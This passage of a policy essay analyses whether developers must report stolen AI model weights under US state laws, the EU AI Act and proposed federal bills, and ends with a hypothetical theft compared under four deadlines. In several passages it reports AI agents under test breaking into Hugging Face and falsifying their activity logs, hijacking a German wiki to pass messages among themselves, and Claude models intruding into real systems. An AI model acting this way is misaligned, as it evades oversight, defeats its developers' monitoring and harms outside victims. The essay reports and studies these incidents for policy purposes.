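There is no federal equivalent, but all three states' laws provide for one. A developer can satisfy the state duty by meeting a federal reporting standard that the state has designated as at least as strict, though it would still have to send New York a copy of each report. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary and does not appear to be such a standard. Its first deadlines, which Reuters reported in December, are 31 December for internal safety teams and outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for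 minimum standards for internal controls, neither of which concerns reporting a theft.

### Europe's five days

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must tell the AI Office about any serious incident without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

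Recital 115 of the Act (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) mentions model theft, accidental leakage and unauthorised releases when it describes the cybersecurity that providers should maintain. A developer therefore has a clear duty to guard its weights, but it is much less clear whether it must report losing them.

The Commission has done little to clear this up. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and not the separate duty for general-purpose models. The details for those models are in the Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

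Under the Code, as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights"; ten days for a death; and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers therefore have half as long to report stolen weights as to report a death, which is sensible if the purpose is to act on the report, since officials may still be able to find the copy or warn its likely targets.

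The Code defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accessing the weights or "associated assets" in secure storage or moving them out of it. The definition does not mention injury. In the invented case, the developer would have to report the theft to Brussels by 6 February, more than four months before it had to notify any American state.

The initial report is fuller than a state report. It covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and anything the developer recommends the authorities do. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it has to record that. A root-cause analysis and any pattern of near misses can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code,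 an incident is resolved when the developer has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the remaining risk. This is hard to apply to a theft. A developer that can't recall the copy might keep filing updates for a long time, or decide fairly early that it has done all it can.

A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a theft could make two arguments. First, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. On that view, a theft that has harmed nobody is only a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The Code mentions near misses only as supporting data in a later report. Second, the developer could point out that the five-day deadline applies when the involvement of its model "led to" a breach, which better describes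 a model that hacks something or copies itself out than a model that someone steals.

Neither argument is very persuasive. The drafters named the exfiltration of weights by unauthorised actors, and the clause would do almost nothing if it applied only after someone had been hurt, because a death or injury has its own deadline. A developer could also lose under the Act itself if the AI Office treated the theft of a model worth billions as serious harm to property. The bigger gap is that the Code is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and a developer that hasn't signed has only the Act's definition of harm and its requirement to report "without undue delay" to go by.

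Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At least one company has used the reporting channel. On 7 September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson would not give the date of the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed on time.

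The wiki case suggests that developers do not insist on the narrowest reading of the Act, since OpenAI filed a report even though taking over an abandoned website injured nobody. This is only one filing, and OpenAI may have made it out of caution. A cautious report under the Act is less risky for a company than a notice to users that leads to a lawsuit. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm is not yet sure this will hold in practice.

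### Using a model without taking its weights

A rival or a criminal may not need a model's weights if they can use the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and that month outsiders used it without permission through a vendor. People with this kind of access can query the model and read its answers, but the weights stay on the servers that run it.

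The three state laws probably don't cover this. A person who sends a model questions cannot read or copy its weights, although one could call this "unauthorized access to" them because every answer depends on them. New York's 2025 text listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" separately from theft of the weights, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference, but the rewrite dropped that item. Even under the 2025 text, Anthropic would have had to report only if the episode gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In any case, none of the three laws would require a report if nobody was injured.

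The European Code may cover outsiders' access to a model through a vendor, depending on whether it counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Code's glossary does not define. Such access does not fit the definition of exfiltration, which concerns weights in secure storage. It is arguably less urgent than a theft, because the developer can close the account. That limits the danger to what the outsiders did and learned before then, and the developer may have records of that.

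Distillation is harder to stop in time. It means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could have in a few weeks.

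No reporting deadline suits distillation. Copying a file happens at a particular time, but distillation consists of ordinary-looking requests that become suspicious only when someone compares thousands of accounts. A developer could reasonably date its discovery to the first odd pattern, to the day it linked the accounts, or to the day it identified the company behind them. None of the American laws requires it to choose among these dates, because distillation takes no weights and these campaigns had injured no identifiable person. The Code's phrase "associated assets" does not obviously cover the model's answers, since the service exists to give them out.

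New York's 2025 text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The law would therefore have covered the developer that made the copy, provided that developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models and the new model was developed or used in New York. The text did not specifically require the developer of the original model to report anything. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version leaves out distilled models.

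### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that has tested these laws most publicly occurred on 11 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It involved no stolen weights. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and published a statement the next day.

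If the count starts on 20 July, a 72-hour deadline like those of New York and Illinois would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI acted before all of them, and according to KQED, a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement. But starting the count on 20 July favours OpenAI, because Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local also reports that the outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed not to examine how well it had responded.

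California did not require a report. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Three of the four categories did not apply because nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

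The remaining category, deception, comes closer to applying than the official view suggests. Arnold and Llerena (2026) set out its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July for the Institute for Law & AI. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

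Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception because public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. At the end of August, the research group METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Snow had testified almost three weeks earlier, so the state's view did not account for that finding. KQED treated the hack as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better because the exemption covers only tests meant to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability.

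The remaining element is the increase in catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest to satisfy because the hack did limited damage. But the clause concerns what the behaviour demonstrates about the future, and one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists is an attack that software carries out on an outside company without human supervision. Whether one such attack shows a *material* increase is a matter of judgement, which the law initially leaves to the developer. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

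A compulsory report might not have revealed much more, since OpenAI's voluntary statement already went beyond the date and short description that SB 53 requires. Outsiders wanted to know how long the company took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how soon it alerted the victim. The state form does not cover any of this.

Few of the people involved defend the present threshold. OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, though its leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is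 not due until January, so outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have had no incidents or have failed to report them.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the allegation is about how OpenAI ran its tests, the state can seek a remedy without showing that the company owed it a report.

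### Incidents found in old records

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases only by searching the records of old tests. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. The deception category fits them less well than it fits the Hugging Face hack, because Anthropic judged the models reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

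All of these deadlines run from discovery, awareness or belief, so a company that never searches its past records for signs of stolen weights never starts one. An attacker who copied a model last year may have left traces that nobody has read. Under the GDPR, a regulator can at least ask why a controller missed the signs. The state AI laws require a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights and to follow that description, so they create similar accountability only if the developer has promised to search.

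From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to all the material it reasonably needs, and publish a redacted copy of its report. The auditor will assess whether the company has followed its own framework and how good its internal controls are. The auditor has no duty to look for thefts of weights, but the audit could reveal one many months after it happened, even if no one had been hurt.

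## The case for and against a short deadline for stolen weights

No American AI law requires a developer to report stolen weights until the theft has hurt somebody. Several reformers want to change that. They borrow their reasoning from breach notification laws, which are based on the idea that people who learn of a theft in time can limit the damage.

### The argument by analogy

The argument has four premises:

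1. Early notice of a theft lets someone reduce the harm it does.
2. For stolen weights, such people exist: security agencies, cloud providers, other AI developers, and the defenders of organisations that a thief is likely to attack.
3. Within days of discovering a theft, a developer knows enough to be useful to them.
4. An early report costs less than the harm it prevents.

The conclusion is that developers should report a theft of weights within days, whether or not any harm has followed.

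California's legislators relied on the first premise in 2002. The second needs a separate argument, because the recipients of a report about stolen weights would not be the victims. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so someone else has to act for them.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show how soon the report should be due. A three-day deadline is better than a fifteen-day one only if somebody can use the extra twelve days.

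### Who could steal weights, and who would notice

RAND based its 2024 study of weight theft on interviews with about 30 specialists, including security staff at the leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes: amateurs; professional criminals looking for easy targets; crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees; state-backed groups on routine operations (the leading countries can run more than 100 a year); and the most capable states on their handful of top-priority operations. It also listed 38 ways to get at weights, such as bribing an employee or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected machine. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real targets.

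RAND also described the security needed to stop each class of attacker. As of mid-2024, it thought no company could use off-the-shelf products to protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Developers' promises have improved unevenly since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could put stronger security controls in place.

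It is harder to say how soon a developer would notice a theft. RAND thought the size of the files would help, since a company can watch for terabytes leaving its network. But it also wrote that most advanced intruders stay for years before anyone discovers them, citing a study of how long secret software flaws last rather than how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage cases in 2025 was only 122 days, though that figure leaves out intrusions nobody has found yet.

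Much depends on how fast the thief copies the weights. Copying a two-terabyte model takes less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second, and a decent monitoring system should catch a transfer that large. At one megabyte a second, hidden in a busy company's ordinary traffic, it takes 23 days. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are kept, so that copying them would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. RAND's interviewees had earlier argued heatedly about whether such limits were worth the inconvenience. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

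As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The leaks that RAND counted in 2023 and 2024 apparently came from people who already had authorised copies. Thefts may be rare, or developers may have missed them or kept quiet about them. Many of RAND's interviewees said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Without a duty to report, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary.

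### What anyone can do about a copy

Nobody can cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen card, so a sceptic can fairly ask what the recipient of a report could do about the theft on the third day or any other day.

A criminal who copies a model to a rented server may leave it there for a few days, and police who know the server's address can ask the hosting company to preserve or disconnect the machine. This wouldn't work against an intelligence service that sends the files straight to its own network.

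The thief's way in may also still be open, at the same developer or at another that uses the same software. Closing it would not undo the first theft but may prevent a second.

The best reply to the sceptic is that the developer still has the model, so defenders could use it to look for the flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find. An older proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, describes how this could work when a developer reports that a model can find flaws in critical software. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would check the claim and then arrange for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch their own flaws. The proposal concerned newly discovered abilities, not theft, but the same steps would work after a theft.

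Some defenders already get early access to powerful models so that they can fix their systems before attackers have anything comparable. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. If the weights were stolen, these defenders would lose their head start without knowing it. A maker of hospital software that had planned its repairs over three months would want to know that it had less time.

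The advantage a thief gets from secret weights fades over time anyway. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a free model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits (programs that use software flaws to break in) about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House's China committee, and adds that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

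This makes the harm from a theft less permanent, but it strengthens the case for reporting quickly. If a stolen model gives a thief an advantage for about five months, a warning has to arrive early in that period to prevent much harm. Under current state laws, a report can be due 144 days after the developer confirmed the theft, as in the case of the May 2027 injury, and by then the advantage would be nearly over. The five-month estimate covers only one ability of one model, though, and other abilities may spread more slowly.

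The case for a short deadline is strongest when the main danger is hacking, because people can patch software in days or weeks. If the stolen model's main danger is help with biological weapons, there is much less anyone can do quickly. Police and intelligence agencies could watch for particular buyers or suppliers, but vaccines and detection systems take much longer to develop.

Early notice can also make things worse, because a state that learns it has been detected can abandon the tools it used, hide its other points of entry and rush to copy whatever it still wants. This is a strong objection to immediate public notice. It is weaker against a confidential report, because the developer will usually alert the thief anyway by shutting the account the thief was using. A developer that calls an agency before shutting the account can at least get advice on whether the same group has broken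 into other companies.

### Whether the recipients are ready

Every kind of recipient the argument mentions exists, but few have prepared for a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing plans for handling security incidents don't fit the most advanced AI, and recommends exercises that simulate the theft of a model. It also calls for standard instructions on when to freeze fine-tuning, cut off customers' access or return to an earlier version of a model. These steps affect only the developer's own copy, so they wouldn't hinder a thief.

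Rosen and Covino would divide the work among several US government agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, would become the central point for information on AI risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, would contribute what companies report, and CISA would get warnings it could act on. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help developers detect intruders. This division of labour is sensible, but the need to propose it suggests that it didn't yet exist.

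The agencies can at least issue a joint warning. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly described large-scale Chinese efforts to copy American models by distillation. That was about seven months after Anthropic published its own account of three such campaigns, so the advisory is better evidence that the agencies can warn an industry than that they can do it within days. The research on notification laws also does not document any regulator using one company's report to protect another.

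Other developers and cloud companies could act faster. If they know the address the data went to and the account or software the thief used, their engineers can search their own logs the same afternoon, without any new legal power. A developer may not want to tell its rivals that it has lost its best model, which is a good reason to go through an agency that can pass on the address without naming the victim.

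Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is of little use if it stays with a state agency that has limited authority, and that the federal government has to take the lead when national security is at stake. This is a reason to choose the recipient carefully, but not a good reason to wait until some agency is ready, because an agency that never receives such reports will have trouble justifying the staff to handle them. Congress would do best to create the duty and the responsible office in the same law.

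### What a developer knows in the first days

Confirming that terabytes left a network can take weeks because investigators have to reconstruct the thief's movements from logs that may be incomplete or altered. An employee who walked out with a drive may have left no trace on the network.

The developer may not be the one who discovers a breach. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model, and were still using it when the press reported on them later that month. A developer could similarly learn of a theft of weights from a reporter's call, and no reporting deadline would shorten the time before that call.

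However, recipients can act before the investigation is finished. Another developer needs the address, the dates and, if known, the thief's method of entry to start searching. An agency needs to know which model was stolen and what the developer's own safety tests found to judge the danger, and those results existed before the theft. Whether the thief got the whole file matters a great deal, but the developer can report that later.

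OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face break-in followed this order. Its July statement linked the intrusion to the company's own tests. The company then gave updates on its blog and at a security conference, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 26 August it identified an unreleased research model as the main driver and described how the agents had worked together, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts. The July statement was useful to the victim even though it lacked most of the explanation.

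Caps on outgoing data would make a first report more informative as well as slowing theft. Suppose the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second and the thief had access for ten days. The thief can have taken at most 86 gigabytes, about 4% of a two-terabyte model, and the developer can work this out on the first day. Without a cap, the developer may have to report that it doesn't know whether the thief took 4% of the model or all of it.

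First reports will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm wastes some time at the agency and at other developers, but only a few companies train models at this level, so agencies would receive far fewer reports than the hundreds of breach reports a day that European data-protection authorities receive. False reassurance, like that in Fireworks' first bulletin, is worse. "No evidence" can mean that nobody kept the records, so a developer's first report should include how far back its logs go.

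### What a report costs

Reporting a suspected theft early is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the theft is real, *B* is the harm that an early report would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of making the report. Suppose the chance is one in five, and the report costs $500,000 in lawyers' fees, staff time and distraction. The report is then worth making if it would prevent more than $2.5 million of harm when the theft is real. These numbers are invented, but the threshold is low for a model that could help with serious cyberattacks. NotPetya, one of the attacks RAND uses as examples, did more than $10 billion of damage.

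The developer bears the burden of reporting a theft (*C*), while outsiders get most of the benefit (*B*). Even a developer that estimated both correctly would therefore report too rarely, which is the main reason to make reporting compulsory.

Companies worry more about the consequences of a leaked report than about staff time. Reports do leak, and the risk grows with the number of people who receive them. This is another reason to keep the first notice short and to explain the technical weakness by phone or in person.

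If news of a real theft makes the developer's shares fall, the fall is mostly not a cost of a short deadline, because investors had been paying too much while the theft was secret. But if a false alarm leaks, shareholders who sell before it is corrected lose money for no reason.

Lawsuits are a more serious worry, given how a judge used Quora's hasty e-mail to its users. But Congress can keep a report to an agency from being used in court, as it did in CIRCIA.

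The hardest drawback to remove is that a company required to report what it finds has a reason to find less. Arnold and Llerena describe a case where a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal and no rule sets how thorough they must be, so the company does best by assessing carelessly. They recommend minimum requirements. For stolen weights, these could come from RAND's middle security levels, which include logging every sensitive interaction with the weights, tracking copies across the network, and checking often for signs of an intruder.

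Monitoring costs far more than sending a report. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development and meet stronger security rules, and it said its own improvements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would burden smaller developers and could protect companies like OpenAI from competition. This is a fair objection to expensive monitoring requirements, but a weak one to a duty to send a short notice. However, the notice rule works well only alongside a more expensive monitoring rule.

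Unclear rules also discourage reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not file a report under the EU's AI Act about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and that uncertainty about what the Act covers may partly explain this. A company's lawyers can apply a test like "someone without permission copied the weights" much more easily than "serious harm" or "materially increased catastrophic risk".

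### Proposals for reporting without harm

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model even if it has harmed nobody. They argue that a government told only about incidents with deaths or enormous damage learns little that it wouldn't have heard anyway. If a full report would get in the way of containing the incident, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details once the incident is resolved or when officials ask for them. They also want regulators to be able to investigate and to adjust the list of reportable events, and they want agencies to share what they learn with allied governments and, where appropriate, with the public.

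They don't suggest a number of hours. They think only the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and that many others, including the Hugging Face break-in, could have looser deadlines. Theft is among their "issues of the highest concern", so it presumably needs a rapid response. Their timing for the detailed report fits theft badly, because the thief still has the copy and so a theft is never resolved in the way a break-in is. A fixed date for that report would be safer.

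An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), calls for a legally required system, run through a government agency, for incidents that occur after a model's public release. Such a system seems to leave out the theft of an unreleased model, which is often a company's most capable one.

Two bills in Congress would remove the injury condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report the incident confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and could amend the report later. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately,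 so a company that failed to report for two months would risk about $60 million. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Republican Nathaniel Moran, allows developers seven days to report stolen weights. It also covers attempts that had a credible prospect of success, so that officials would hear about a thief who nearly got the weights and might try elsewhere. The developer must supplement its first report as it learns more. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rule.

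The Moran bill deals better with companies' fear of lawsuits, and its mandatory supplemental reports are closer to the GDPR's phased notification. The FRONTIER Act requires faster reporting. Both bills increase the number of people who know about an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general can opt in to receive the reports. Under the Moran bill, the Commerce Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Legislators have good reasons for wanting to know, but under either bill, news of a theft could leak and alert the thief, who would then be harder to catch.

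Neither bill's clause on weights would cover the theft of ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone can pass on an algorithmic insight in a brief conversation, so a company would often have no event from which to count 72 hours.

### One theft under four rules

A hypothetical theft shows what the different deadlines would change. A thief has spent 23 days using a contractor's login to copy a developer's unreleased model to a rented server abroad. The model is unusually good at hacking. On Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), an engineer finds the transfers. The developer reasonably believes that someone has taken at least part of the weights, and blocks the account.

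On day 5 the developer learns that the thief got in through a flaw in remote-access software that two other AI developers also use. The server rental ends on day 8, and the thief moves the copy somewhere unknown. On day 10 the developer confirms that the copy is complete. On day 12 the thief tries the same flaw at one of the other developers. On day 45 a criminal group that has bought the model attacks hospitals.

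| Day | 72 hours to a regulator | 15 days to a regulator | Public notice at once | Confidential report in 72 hours, public notice on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the developer knows | Only the developer knows | The thief reads the news and moves the copy | Only the developer knows |
| 3 | Police can ask the hosting company to preserve the server | Nobody outside can act | The hosting company finds an empty server | Police can ask the hosting company to preserve the server |
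| 5–6 | The regulator can warn both other developers about the flaw | Nobody outside can act | The developer has to choose between hiding the flaw and telling every criminal about it | The regulator can warn both other developers about the flaw |
| 12 | The second developer has had six days to close the flaw | The thief probably gets in | The second developer may be safe, but other attackers may be trying the flaw | The second developer has had six days to close the flaw |
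| 15 | Selected software makers are already patching | The regulator gets a fuller report and starts work | Software makers are patching, with whatever details the developer has published | Selected software makers are already patching |
| 30 | Hospitals outside the regulator's contacts know nothing | Hospitals outside the regulator's contacts know nothing | Everyone has known for a month | Everyone learns of the theft, and the flaw is closed |
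| 45 | The regulator's contacts have had 42 days to prepare | The regulator's contacts have had 30 days to prepare | Everyone has had 45 days, mostly without useful details | The regulator's contacts have had 42 days, everyone else 15 |

The 15-day report is the most accurate, because by then the developer knows that the copy is complete, but it comes a week after the server rental ends and three days after the second break-in. Under a seven-day limit, as in the Moran bill, the report arrives the day before the rental ends. That leaves little time for a request to a foreign hosting company, but it leaves five days to protect the other developer.

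Immediate public notice reaches the most people, and nobody can suppress it. Hospitals and software makers that no agency would think to call could start preparing on the first day. But they would know only that somebody has a dangerous model, and they have already heard the advice to update their software. The notice would also reach the thief, who could use it at once.

For the first 30 days, the confidential report with later publication has the same effects as the plain 72-hour report. After that, the regulator can't keep the theft secret. Even if it loses the file or decides that the theft is embarrassing, the hospitals find out on day 30, and reporters can ask what the regulator did in the first month. A publication date also helps an honest regulator, because other companies have to take its private warnings more seriously if the facts will soon be public. This option looks like the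 best of the four.

The example favours a short deadline, but the case would be weaker under other facts. If the thief is an intelligence service that copied the model straight to its own network, there is no server to preserve. If no other developer uses the flawed software, the warning on day 6 protects nobody. If both are true, the remaining benefit is the 12 extra days that defenders get to patch. And if the developer finds the theft only after 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, most of the harm that early notice could prevent may already have happened, and the difference between 3 days and 15 matters much less.

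Suppose instead that the alarm is false, and the developer discovers on day 10 that the transfers contained only test files. Under the 15-day rule, it would never have reported anything. Under either confidential rule, it would correct its report, and the regulator would pass the correction to the two other developers, who would have fixed a real flaw in the meantime. If it had given immediate public notice, it would spend months explaining that its model had not been stolen, and some people would not believe it.

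Thirty days is partly a guess. It should be long enough to fix a flaw and short enough to leave defenders some time, and a named official could extend it for a limited period, as the US Attorney General can for listed companies' public filings. The SEC's four-day rule complicates the deadline for those companies. If the developer in the example were listed and decided on day 0 that the theft was material, its public filing would be due on Friday 5 March, one day after its confidential report. Unless the Attorney General agreed in time to a delay, the thief could read about the theft in that filing while the copy was still on the rented server.
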